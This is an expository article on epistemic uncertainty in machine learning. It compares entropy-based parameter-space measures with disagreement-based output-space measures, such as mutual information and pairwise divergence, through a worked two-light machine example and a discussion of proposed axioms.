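# Measuring epistemic uncertainty by the spread of the parameters or by the disagreement of the predictions

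## The two ways of measuring what a model does not know

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model of the world is right. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers measure it to tell when more data would help, or when a program should hand a decision to a person. There are two broad ways to measure it. Parameter-space measures capture how much of the space of possible models is still plausible, and output-space measures capture how much the predictions of those plausible models differ. The two often rise and fall together, but they can rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders.

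An example adapted from Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, shows how the two measures can rank people's uncertainty in opposite orders. A machine has a button and two lights, and each press turns on either red or green. Ruth and Omar have never pressed it. Ruth thinks the chance of green could be anything from zero to one, and considers every value equally likely. Omar is sure that the machine shows the same colour at every press, but has no idea which colour. Both give green a chance of one half on the first press. Ruth is more uncertain about the machine if we count the possibilities that remain, because she has ruled out nothing, while Omar has ruled out everything except two extremes. But Omar's two possibilities contradict each other completely, so he is more uncertain if we compare predictions.

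### The terms

A parameter is a quantity that determines a model's predictions. The machine's parameter is its bias θ, the chance that the green light comes on. A model with θ = 0.7 predicts a 70% chance of green on each press.

A posterior is the probability distribution over parameter values that describes what someone believes given the evidence so far. Ruth's is flat from 0 to 1. Omar's is a two-point posterior, with half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. Neither of them has any evidence yet, so a statistician would say "prior". But the measures take only the distribution as input, and the literature uses "posterior" for both. Because θ is itself a probability, the posterior here is also called a second-order distribution.

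The averaged prediction, or posterior predictive distribution, is what remains after averaging the predictions of all parameter values, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ

Ruth and Omar have the same averaged prediction, an even chance of green, but no parameter value that Omar considers possible predicts an even chance. Schweighofer and colleagues stress that, in general, there may be no plausible model that agrees with the average.

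Entropy is the average surprise of a random outcome, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. For a continuous quantity such as θ, an integral replaces the sum, giving the differential entropy, h(θ) = −∫ p(θ) log p(θ) dθ. Unlike discrete entropy, differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units of θ. A flat distribution over an interval of length L has differential entropy log L, which is negative when L is below 1. Writing a coin's bias as a percentage instead of a fraction adds log 100 to the differential entropy, even though we know no more or less about the bias.

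The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two predictions. It is the extra surprise, on average, of someone who predicts with q while the outcomes in fact follow p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

If the machine shows green nine times in ten and someone predicts an even chance, the extra surprise is about 0.53 bits per press. If the machine shows green half the time and the person predicts nine in ten, it is about 0.74 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, and it is infinite when q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p.

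Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew the right parameter value, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that value. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a vocabulary question. Nobody can say whether the next flip will be heads or tails. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

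Hüllermeier and Waegeman also describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total, a common description that causes problems. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the standard measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic although no amount of training data reduces it. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that "reducible" means little until one specifies whether the reduction comes from more data, more computation or a richer class of models. It is safer to use "epistemic" to mean ignorance of the parameter and to treat separately the question of what would reduce that ignorance.

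### The entropy split

Most of the literature measures epistemic uncertainty with a term from a simple identity about entropy. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, criticise that identity at length and still take it as the dominant approach. It takes three lines to derive. Start from the entropy of the averaged prediction, and use the fact that p(y) is an average of p(y|θ) over the posterior. Writing E for that average,

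H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) = E[ −Σ p(y|θ) log p(y) ]

The quantity inside the brackets is the surprise of someone who predicts with the average while θ is the true bias. Now replace log p(y) by log p(y|θ) − log [p(y|θ) / p(y)] and collect terms:

H(Y) = E[ H(Y|θ) ] + E[ D( p(y|θ) ‖ p(y) ) ]

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the plausible models' predictions, and researchers interpret it as the aleatoric part. The second term is the average divergence of those predictions from their mean.

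This second term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameter, I(Y;θ). By definition, mutual information is the expected drop in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, here H(Y) − E[H(Y|θ)], and the line above shows that the drop equals the average divergence. So the standard split reads

H(Y) = E[ H(Y|θ) ] + I(Y;θ)

and its epistemic term is, quite literally, a measure of disagreement. If all plausible parameter values make the same prediction, every divergence is zero and so is the mutual information, however many such values there are.

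Logarithms are not essential to any of this. Alamri and colleagues derive the same kind of split for every strictly proper loss, meaning a scoring rule under which people do best, by their own lights, only if they report their true probabilities. With a squared-error score the split becomes the familiar law of total variance, and for the machine it is

Var(Y) = E[ θ(1−θ) ] + Var(θ)

Here the disagreement term is the variance of θ itself, so it also measures how widely the posterior spreads. But "spread" in everyday speech covers two ideas. Variance measures how far apart the plausible values lie, while entropy measures how many values share the probability and how evenly. Omar's posterior has only two values, and they are as far apart as they can be.

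### One number, two readings

It is tempting to suppose that mutual information comes in a parameter version and an outcome version. It does not. Written out in full, it is the average, over pairs of a parameter value and an outcome, of log [p(y|θ) / p(y)]. Multiply the top and the bottom of the fraction by p(θ) and the expression becomes

log [ p(θ,y) / ( p(θ) p(y) ) ]

in which the parameter and the outcome play the same role. Hence, wherever the entropies exist,

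I(Y;θ) = H(Y) − E[ H(Y|θ) ] = h(θ) − E[ h(θ|Y) ]

What the parameter would teach about the outcome is exactly what the outcome would teach about the parameter.

Omar could work out the colour of the next light from the bias, or the bias from the colour. Ruth would learn less from either. Even if Ruth knew the bias, the colour would usually still depend partly on chance, and seeing one colour would give Ruth only a little information about where in the whole range the bias lies.

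Researchers have used both readings. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) points out that Houlsby and colleagues proposed the split in 2011 for choosing which data to label, where the aim is to learn about the parameter. Later authors used the same number to measure uncertainty about the outcome, which the symmetry justifies.

It follows that the clean contrast is between the mutual information and the entropy of the parameter. Rearranging the last identity shows how they are related:

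h(θ) = I(Y;θ) + E[ h(θ|Y) ]

The entropy of the parameter is the mutual information, which is how much one outcome would reduce uncertainty about the parameter on average, plus the average uncertainty that would remain afterwards. An output-space measure ignores that remainder. Since E[H(Y|θ)] cannot be negative, mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is at most one bit for one press of a machine with two lights. The entropy of the parameter can be much larger. If a hidden dial with a thousand equally likely positions sets the machine's behaviour, the entropy of its position is nearly ten bits, and one press can remove at most one bit on average.

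### Weights, predicted probabilities and outcomes

"Parameter space" is ambiguous because "parameters" can mean a model's weights or the probabilities it predicts. A neural network that sorts photographs has internal weights w, often millions of them. Given a photograph x, the network uses these weights to produce a list of predicted probabilities, say 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The outcome is the photograph's actual label. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these three levels in its notation. A function with weights w maps x to probabilities θ, and θ fixes the distribution of the label y.

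The coin-like example has no weights. Its parameter, the bias θ, is already a predicted probability, so a posterior over θ is a posterior over predictions. Wimmer and colleagues work at this level throughout, starting from a distribution over predicted probabilities and omitting from their notation whatever produced it, such as a posterior over a network's weights.

Mutual information is the same whether we average over weights or over predicted probabilities. The label depends on the weights only through the predicted probabilities, so all weight settings that give the same θ for a photograph have the same divergence from the averaged prediction. Entropy, however, can differ between the two levels. If a posterior spreads over a vast region of weights that all give the same predictions, the entropy of w is large while θ has no spread. A uniform posterior over weights also doesn't generally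 produce a uniform distribution over probabilities, because the network maps weights to probabilities nonlinearly. The claim that epistemic uncertainty should be highest for "the uniform distribution" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether the distribution is uniform over weights or over probabilities.

In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) make a related distinction between inference uncertainty, which concerns the parameters, and predictive uncertainty, which concerns future observations. They say people often blur the two. In physics, the parameter itself is sometimes the goal, as when a cosmologist estimates the Hubble constant. Predictive uncertainty has the practical advantage that anyone can check a forecast against the next observation, whereas the true parameter cannot be observed.

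### Two positions on the uniform posterior

One of the axioms that Wimmer and colleagues propose is that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should reach its maximum when the posterior over predicted probabilities is uniform, because a uniform posterior is the customary way to express complete ignorance. On this view, Omar already knows something substantial, since he knows that chance plays no part in the machine. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting the uncertainty estimates of classifiers, restates the argument by saying that to know there is no aleatoric uncertainty is to know something about the process that generates the data, which a uniform posterior does not express.

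In their 2023 paper, Schweighofer and colleagues reject the case for the uniform posterior. They grant that the principle of maximum entropy, the rule of assuming no more than one knows, points to Ruth. But they reply that this principle captures uncertainty in the parameter space, while someone who has to predict the light is concerned with the output space. That person cares how much the predictions of the possible models differ, however many models there are. They conclude that the two-point posterior should score highest. They also object to mutual information as it stands, because it measures each model against the averaged prediction, which need not be the truth. They propose comparing the plausible models with one another instead. Their measure, the expected pairwise divergence, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of two parameter values drawn independently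 from the posterior.

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a belief like Omar's to show how much definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. His uncertainty is nearly minimal if it is defined by the number of plausible models, but maximal if it is defined by how much their predictions disagree. Other researchers define it by how much training data lies near the case at hand, so they can't assess the example without that information.

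The mathematics is not in dispute. Wimmer and colleagues accept that mutual information is correctly highest for the two-point posterior, but say that it behaves as a measure of conflict, whereas epistemic uncertainty, as commonly understood, calls for a measure of ignorance. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for all the distinct quantities that researchers want to discuss. Sale and colleagues, whom Alamri and colleagues quote, answered in 2026 that the distinction is sound and that the alleged failures come from particular mathematical frameworks.

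## A machine with two lights: uniform, beta and two-point posteriors compared

The machine of Schweighofer and colleagues is simple enough that the measures can be checked by hand. Ruth's posterior is uniform and Omar's is two-point. Two more posteriors come from the beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b). Ruth's posterior is Beta(1, 1). Each green light adds one to a and each red light adds one to b, so after four greens and four reds Ruth would hold Beta(5, 5), whose density is a hump centred on one half. The density of Beta(1/2, 1/2) is U-shaped. It rises steeply towards 0 and 1 but is positive everywhere between them. Omar's posterior is not a beta distribution, but Beta(a, a) approaches it as a shrinks towards zero.

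All four posteriors have a mean of one half. Anyone who holds one of them gives green an even chance on the next press, and the averaged prediction has an entropy of one bit every time. On the other measures they differ. (A nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. Logarithms below are natural.)

| Posterior over θ | Differential entropy (nats) | Variance | Mutual information (bits) | Expected pairwise divergence (nats) |
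|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Ruth) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.279 | 0.5 |
| Beta(5, 5) | −0.481 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.1 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | −0.242 | 0.125 | 0.443 | 1 |
| Two-point (Omar) | −∞ | 0.25 | 1 | ∞ |

Omar ranks last by differential entropy but first by variance, mutual information and expected pairwise divergence. Ruth has higher differential entropy than the U-shaped posterior but scores lower on the other three measures.

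### Working out the numbers

Ruth's density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and log 1 is 0, so her differential entropy is zero. The average of θ² under her posterior is 1/3. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

For the mutual information, start from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Then subtract the average entropy of the machines that Ruth considers possible:

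E[ H(Y|θ) ] = −∫ [ θ log θ + (1−θ) log(1−θ) ] dθ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

That leaves an epistemic uncertainty of log 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 nats, or 0.279 bits. Wimmer and colleagues report the same split, with 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic.

The expected pairwise divergence needs two biases, θ and θ′, drawn independently from Ruth's posterior. Suppose someone predicts with θ′ while θ is the true bias. The average surprise is

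−E[θ] E[log θ′] − E[1−θ] E[log(1−θ′)] = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

because the integral of log θ from 0 to 1 is −1. Half of this one nat is the entropy that the true machine would produce anyway. The other half is the expected pairwise divergence.

The beta rows follow the same steps with the digamma function ψ, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Its one useful property here is that ψ(x+1) = ψ(x) + 1/x. A survey of neural networks that predict whole second-order distributions, *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), gives the differential entropy of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two outcomes. With two outcomes the formula becomes

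h(θ) = log B(a,b) + (a+b−2) ψ(a+b) − (a−1) ψ(a) − (b−1) ψ(b)

where B(a,b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. For Beta(5, 5) the constant is 1/630, and the digamma terms add up to 8 × (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9). The result is −6.446 + 5.965 = −0.481.

Malinin and Gales derive the average entropy of the predictions in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018). With m = a/(a+b) for the mean, it is

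E[ H(Y|θ) ] = ψ(a+b+1) − m ψ(a+1) − (1−m) ψ(b+1)

For Beta(5, 5), the expected conditional entropy is 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.646 nats, which leaves 0.048 nats (0.069 bits) of mutual information. For Beta(1/2, 1/2), it is 2 log 2 − 1, which leaves 1 − log 2 = 0.307 nats (0.443 bits).

The pairwise divergence turns out to be much simpler. A general formula for the expected divergence between draws from two Dirichlet distributions appears in *Bayesian estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for categorical sytems* (2023). Here both draws come from the same beta distribution, so the average surprise of predicting with the wrong bias is

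m [ ψ(a+b) − ψ(a) ] + (1−m) [ ψ(a+b) − ψ(b) ]

Now subtract the average entropy. Each digamma term meets a partner whose argument is larger by one, so only reciprocals remain:

m/a + (1−m)/b − 1/(a+b) = 1/(a+b) + 1/(a+b) − 1/(a+b) = 1/(a+b)

The expected pairwise divergence of any Beta(a, b) is therefore exactly 1/(a+b) nats. The sum a+b grows by one with every press, whatever the colour. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(5, 5) have the same pairwise divergence, 0.1 nats, although the variance of Beta(9, 1) is only 0.008.

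*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) used the pairwise divergence to measure how diverse a group of models is, before the argument over the machine began. The paper also introduced the reverse mutual information, which is the average divergence of the averaged prediction from each model's prediction. The mutual information takes the same divergence in the opposite direction. The pairwise divergence is the sum of the mutual information and the reverse mutual information, which for Ruth is 0.193 + 0.307 = 0.5 nats.

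Malinin and Gales held that only mutual information lets total uncertainty be split cleanly. Schweighofer and colleagues call this a mistake. Adding the average entropy to the pairwise divergence also gives a total, which is the average surprise when one plausible model predicts and another is true. For Ruth, this total is one nat, as calculated above.

### Where the rankings part

When a is very large, Beta(a, a) represents near-certainty that the machine is fair. At a = 1 it is Ruth's posterior, and as a approaches zero it approaches Omar's. As a falls, probability moves away from the middle, and the variance, mutual information and pairwise divergence all keep rising. Differential entropy rises only until a = 1, then falls as the probability concentrates at the two ends.

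The measures agree about every hump-shaped posterior in the family but move in opposite directions for U-shaped ones. Someone who starts with the same beliefs as Ruth and watches a machine with a bias near one half would hardly notice the difference between the measures.

Omar's entry of minus infinity is a limit, because his posterior has no density. If we replace each of his two points with an interval of width w, the differential entropy is log 2w, which falls without bound as w shrinks. A person who is certain that the machine is fair also gets minus infinity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use such a person to show that averaging hides the difference between knowing that a coin is fair and having a uniform belief about its bias, since both lead to the same prediction. Differential entropy distinguishes those two states, but it cannot distinguish the person who knows the bias from Omar, who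 cannot tell whether it is 0 or 1. The other three measures give that person zero and Omar their highest value.

The infinity disappears if the bias can take only finitely many values. If the hidden dial sets the bias to one of a thousand evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, ordinary entropy applies. The posteriors then rank in the same order as before, with about 10.0 bits for the uniform, 9.6 for Beta(1/2, 1/2), 9.3 for Beta(5, 5) and 1 for Omar's.

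### Equal volume, unequal disagreement

Two posteriors can rule out the same amount of parameter space and still give very different predictions. Suppose a reliable mechanic tells Ruth either that θ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, or that it lies below 0.25 or above 0.75. In both cases her posterior is flat over a total length of one half, and its differential entropy is log 1/2, or −0.693 nats.

The mutual information is about 0.06 bits for the middle half and 0.50 bits for the outer quarters. The pairwise divergence is 0.09 nats for the middle half and 0.91 nats for the outer quarters. A machine from the middle half is always fairly unpredictable, so knowing its exact bias would help little in predicting the next light. A machine from the outer quarters strongly favours one colour, but Ruth does not know which.

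Ruth's original posterior is an even mixture of these two, and all three have the same averaged prediction, so the original's mutual information, 0.28 bits, is exactly halfway between theirs. If the mechanic says "outer quarters", Ruth's differential entropy falls while her mutual information rises. She has learned something true about the machine, but the predictions that remain plausible disagree more than before.

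Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that, in general, entropy stays the same when probability moves from one part of the range to another. They suggest that variance would do better, but add that it also has a defect, because the uniform posterior does not have the largest variance. Here variance separates the two cases. It is 0.021 for the middle half and 0.146 for the outer quarters.

Alamri and colleagues show why variance and mutual information usually stay close together. If every plausible bias lies between ε and 1−ε, the mutual information in nats satisfies

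2 Var(θ) ≤ I(Y;θ) ≤ Var(θ) / [ 2ε(1−ε) ]

For the middle half, these limits are 0.042 and 0.056, and the true value is 0.043. The upper limit gets looser as the range gets closer to 0 and 1, where a small difference in bias can make a large difference in surprise.

### Equal disagreement, unequal volume

Two posteriors can also have the same mutual information but very different volumes. Ruth's uniform posterior rules out no value of θ, and its mutual information is 0.279 bits. A posterior with half its probability on θ = 0.2 and half on θ = 0.8 rules out every other value, yet its mutual information is almost the same. Its averaged prediction gives each light a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each of the two possible machines has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits. Moving the two points to about 0.1997 and 0.8003 makes the tie exact.

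Schweighofer and colleagues construct a tie of this kind between a uniform posterior, a beta posterior and a mixture of point masses, and they treat it as a weakness of mutual information. Their pairwise measure ranks Ruth's uniform posterior above the two points at 0.2 and 0.8. For the two points, half of all pairs repeat the same bias and have zero divergence, and the other half have a divergence of 0.832 nats, so the average is 0.416 nats, against 0.5 for Ruth. Variance ranks the two points higher, at 0.09 against 0.083. The rankings differ because pairwise divergence gives more weight to the extreme machines that Ruth still considers possible, those that almost never show one of the colours.

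The tie does not seem to be a defect of mutual information itself. A measure of disagreement need not reflect the number of plausible values, and Schweighofer and colleagues themselves say that this number does not matter for prediction. The example does show that output-space measures can also conflict with one another.

### The untried deterministic machine

Schweighofer and colleagues defend ranking Omar's posterior highest by considering his position before the first press. If Omar adopts the model that predicts green and the light is red, his surprise is as great as it could be. One press will show him for certain which model is right. Until then, they argue, his epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, and they regard the infinite pairwise divergence as the right answer.

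The surprise can be infinite only for someone who picks one of the two models and predicts with it as if it were certain. Omar, who averages over both possibilities, gives green an even chance, so his surprise is one bit whichever light comes on. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in a framework that classifies measures by which model predicts and by what stands in for the unknown truth. In their experiments, measures worked best when they matched the model used to make the predictions. They also note that only a comparison with the averaged prediction guarantees a finite value.

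Infinite values are a drawback when the purpose is to rank situations. As Alamri and colleagues point out, pairwise divergence can become infinite when some plausible models give an outcome zero probability and others do not. A person might be 99% sure that the machine shows green once in a hundred presses and think there is a 1% chance that it never does. The two predictions are almost identical, and the mutual information is less than 0.0002 bits, yet the expected pairwise divergence is infinite, the same as Omar's. So this measure ranks Omar first only in a tie with people who have hardly any doubt about the next light. Mutual information and variance better support the claim that his posterior is the unique maximum, because they stay finite and reach their highest values there.

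Other measures of disagreement reach their maximum at the same point. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the variance of each outcome's predicted probability by its mean, then halves the total across outcomes. This gives 0.5 for Omar and 0.17 for Ruth.

### What Omar already knows

Wimmer and colleagues object that someone who has excluded chance, as Omar has, "undoubtedly knows more than nothing". On the dial with a thousand settings, Omar already has about nine of the ten bits that Ruth lacks, because he knows that only the two end settings are possible.

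Wimmer and colleagues' second complaint is about Ruth's row. If her posterior stands for complete ignorance, one would expect all of her uncertainty to be epistemic, yet the standard split classes 0.72 of the one bit as aleatoric. They point out that Ruth cannot know this. She can infer only that the machine's true entropy lies between zero and one bit, and 0.72 is an average over machines that she cannot tell apart.

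*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) takes the parameter-space side more generally and argues that a measure of subjective uncertainty should focus on the second-order distribution, not on the averaged prediction. It measures uncertainty by volume. This matters for Omar because, as the paper accepts, some posteriors have zero volume even though they leave more than one value possible.

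Both sides describe Omar correctly. He knows nine of the ten bits that determine the dial's setting, but the next light depends only on the bit he lacks. Ruth has far more of the machine left to discover than he does, yet Omar's nine bits don't yet help someone who has to name the next colour, because he and Ruth make the same forecast. Whether only one of these quantities should be called "epistemic" is a question about axioms, while how much a wrong forecast matters depends on the bet.

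### One press

Now someone presses the button and the light is green. By Bayes' rule, every bias gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to green, which is θ itself. The new chance of green is therefore E[θ²] / E[θ]. When the mean is one half, this simplifies to

p(green again) = 1/2 + 2 Var(θ)

After one green light, the chance of green moves from 0.5 to 6/11, or about 0.55, for Beta(5, 5). It moves to 2/3 for Ruth, 3/4 for the holder of Beta(1/2, 1/2), and 1 for Omar. The size of the move depends on the variance alone, so it ranks the posteriors in the same order as the output-space columns. Differential entropy does not determine the size of the move. The middle half and the outer quarters have equal differential entropy, but one green light moves the chance to 0.54 for the first and 0.79 for the second.

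Ruth's update also confirms the symmetry of mutual information. After a green light, her density is 2θ, with a differential entropy of 1/2 − log 2 = −0.193 nats. A red light would have given the mirror-image density, which has the same entropy. Either way, her uncertainty about the bias falls by 0.193 nats, which equals the mutual information before the press.

After one press, Ruth still has most of her doubt about the next light. Her mutual information falls from 0.279 to 0.197 bits, and her pairwise divergence from 1/2 to 1/3. Omar's mutual information falls from one bit to zero and his pairwise divergence from infinity to zero, so he moves from the top of both rankings to the bottom. His differential entropy is minus infinity both before and after the press, although the press removed all his uncertainty about the machine.

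## Must a uniform posterior count as maximal ignorance?

Ruth's uniform posterior scores highest on differential entropy, and Omar's two-point posterior scores highest on mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues try to decide between such rankings with axioms, properties that any measure of uncertainty should have. One axiom ranks the uniform posterior highest. Another, about spread, ranks the two-point posterior above it, so no measure can fully satisfy both.

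### The axioms and the reasons for them

Write EU(Q) for the epistemic uncertainty that a measure assigns to a posterior Q. Three of the axioms matter here:

- **A2.** EU(uniform) ≥ EU(Q) for every posterior Q.
- **A3.** Weak version: EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) whenever Q′ is a mean-preserving spread of Q. Strict version: EU(Q′) > EU(Q) in every such case.
- **A5.** If Q′ and Q differ only in their means, then EU(Q′) = EU(Q).

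Wimmer and colleagues apply A2 and A3 to total uncertainty as well.

A mean-preserving spread scatters a distribution more widely and leaves its mean where it was. Formally, we draw θ from Q and add noise Z that averages zero whatever θ was:

θ′ = θ + Z, with E[Z | θ] = 0

If someone is sure that the bias is 0.5 and then comes to think it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the new belief is a mean-preserving spread of the old one.

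The case for A2 rests on the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace: someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probability. A learner who has seen no data is as uninformed as possible, so their epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. The argument for A3 is that a wider spread leaves more hypotheses plausible. The argument for A5 is that two intervals of the same width seem to express equal knowledge of the bias, wherever they lie.

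Mutual information ranks Omar first because it is a "measure of conflict rather than ignorance", as Wimmer and colleagues put it in their conference slides. Ruth gives much of her probability to machines that hardly differ from the average, and those add little conflict.

Wimmer and colleagues are also willing to drop the standard assumption that total uncertainty is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Suppose epistemic and total uncertainty are measured on the same scale and both start at their maximum. Under that assumption, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a machine that is random. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the aleatoric part.

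### Spreading the uniform out to two points

Pick a machine at random from Ruth's posterior and press its button once. Then replace it with a machine that always shows the colour that came up. The bias θ has become 1 with probability θ, and 0 with probability 1−θ. For every starting value, the average change is

θ(1−θ) + (1−θ)(−θ) = 0

The new bias is 1 with probability E[θ], which is one half. This distribution is Omar's posterior, so Omar's posterior is a mean-preserving spread of Ruth's.

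A2 implies that Omar's epistemic uncertainty is at most Ruth's, while the strict version of A3 implies that it is greater. No measure can satisfy both, and the same contradiction arises for total uncertainty. Adding more lights does not remove the contradiction, because we can always replace a list of probabilities with certainty about one outcome drawn from that list.

Under the weak version of A3, the two axioms are compatible only if Ruth and Omar tie. Every posterior between theirs must then tie as well, including Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the flat posterior on the outer quarters of the range, which Ruth held after the mechanic ruled out the middle half. One such measure is the variance of θ, capped at Ruth's value of 1/12. It satisfies A2, A5 and the weak version of A3, but it does not increase when disagreement exceeds Ruth's.

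A3 leaves many pairs of posteriors unranked. For example, a posterior with half its probability on 0.2 and half on 0.8 has almost the same mutual information as Ruth's uniform posterior, but neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. A3 conflicts with A2 because the posterior split evenly between 0 and 1 is a mean-preserving spread of every other posterior with a mean of one half, including the uniform.

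### Mutual information satisfies the spread axiom

Wimmer and colleagues' Proposition 4 states that mutual information violates A3. Under their own definition of a mean-preserving spread, this is false. Write H(θ) for the entropy of one press of a machine with bias θ, and m for the mean of the posterior. Then

I(Y;θ) = H(m) − E[ H(θ) ]

A mean-preserving spread leaves m alone, so the first term stays the same. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the bias, which means that its graph bends downwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, scattering θ around its old value therefore lowers the average entropy:

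E[ H(θ + Z) | θ ] ≤ H(θ)

The inequality is strict unless Z is zero. The second term therefore falls and the mutual information rises, so mutual information satisfies even the strict version of A3.

Wimmer and colleagues' example for the proposition moves from a posterior with half its probability on 0.45 and half on 0.95 to the uniform posterior. The means are 0.70 and 0.50, so neither posterior is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, the direction they wanted. They even note that epistemic uncertainty "actually gets higher rather than lower". Their slides repeat all the axioms but illustrate violations only of A2 and A5.

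Later papers have nevertheless repeated the claim. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, cite it as a reason to look for new measures. *Not Just How Much, But Where* presents satisfying A3 as an advantage of its measure over exact mutual information. Both measures satisfy the strict version, and both necessarily break A2.

The criticism of total uncertainty is correct. The entropy of the averaged prediction depends only on the mean, so a mean-preserving spread never changes it. The entropy therefore satisfies the weak version of A3 but not the strict one.

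The same proof works for every strictly proper loss, not just the logarithmic one. The disagreement term that Alamri and colleagues derive for such a loss has the form E[φ(θ)] − φ(m), where φ is a strictly convex function determined by the loss. Jensen's inequality applies as before, so all these measures satisfy strict A3 and violate A2.

Sale and colleagues remark that nobody had shown whether the expected pairwise divergence has the spread property. It has the weak form, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, but not the strict form, because the expected divergence can be infinite even when the posterior could spread further.

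### Moving an interval along the range

Mutual information violates A5, but by less than Wimmer and colleagues report. They compare a uniform posterior between 0.3 and 0.7 with one between 0.45 and 0.85, and give values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Computing the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, which match the 0.027 and 0.030 nats that Alamri and colleagues report. The shift therefore raises mutual information by about a tenth rather than doubling it.

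The effect grows towards the ends of the range. Moving the interval to between 0.6 and 1 gives 0.068 bits. The effect can be much larger for narrow posteriors. Suppose one person thinks the chance of green is either 49% or 51%, another thinks it is either zero or 2%, and each considers their two possibilities equally likely. The gap between the possibilities is the same, but the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits for the first person and 0.010 bits for the second, about 35 times as much. The second person would know which bias is right after a single green light, while the first would learn almost nothing from one press.

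Alamri and colleagues prove that disagreement is unaffected by every such shift only if φ is quadratic, which for the machine means squared-error loss. The idea of the proof is short. Take two equally likely biases at a small distance h on either side of a. Their disagreement is about

½ h² φ″(a)

where φ″ is the curvature of φ. If sliding the pair along the range never changes this number, the curvature must be the same everywhere, and only a quadratic function has constant curvature. For the logarithmic loss, the curvature is 1/[a(1−a)]. It equals 4 at the centre and about 101 at a = 0.01.

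Accepting A5 rules out an unlimited penalty for expecting things that almost never happen. Suppose a model keeps giving green a fixed positive probability while the true chance of green shrinks towards zero. Under some losses, the penalty for this mismatch grows without limit, but Alamri and colleagues show that it stays bounded under quadratic losses.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* defends breaking A5 on practical grounds. The variance of a predicted probability with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1−μ), so if an outcome has an average predicted probability of 1%, the variance is below 0.01 however strongly the plausible models disagree. A measure that nearly vanishes for rare outcomes gives poor warning when the outcome is a disease that threatens a patient's sight. The paper divides the variance by the mean, which removes this suppression but violates A5. The argument is persuasive for rare dangers,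 but it is based on what the prediction is used for. Wimmer and colleagues could reply that how much a person knows about the bias should not depend on that use.

### Where later papers put the maximum

Sale and Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the paper by Wimmer and colleagues, changed the axiom in their 2023 paper with Bengs and Caprio. If each remaining candidate gives some outcome probability 1, there is no aleatoric uncertainty. They write that epistemic uncertainty should then be greatest when the possible outcomes are equally probable. With two lights, that is Omar's posterior. They acknowledge that this departs from Wimmer and colleagues, but they keep the uniform posterior as a maximum of total uncertainty.

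Their own measure is how far one would have to move the posterior's probability to collect it all on a single prediction. For the machine, this is the average distance of θ from its median, which is 0.5 for Omar, 0.25 for Ruth and 0.12 for the holder of Beta(5, 5). Total uncertainty is one minus the larger of the two averaged probabilities, which is 0.5 for all three. Sale and colleagues prove that total uncertainty is at its maximum for every posterior whose averaged prediction is even, so the uniform shares that maximum with the posterior of someone who is certain that the machine is fair.

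Their measure satisfies A5 and the weak version of A3, but not the strict version. A posterior with half its probability on 0.25 and half on 0.75 scores 0.25, the same as Ruth's posterior, although hers is a mean-preserving spread of it.

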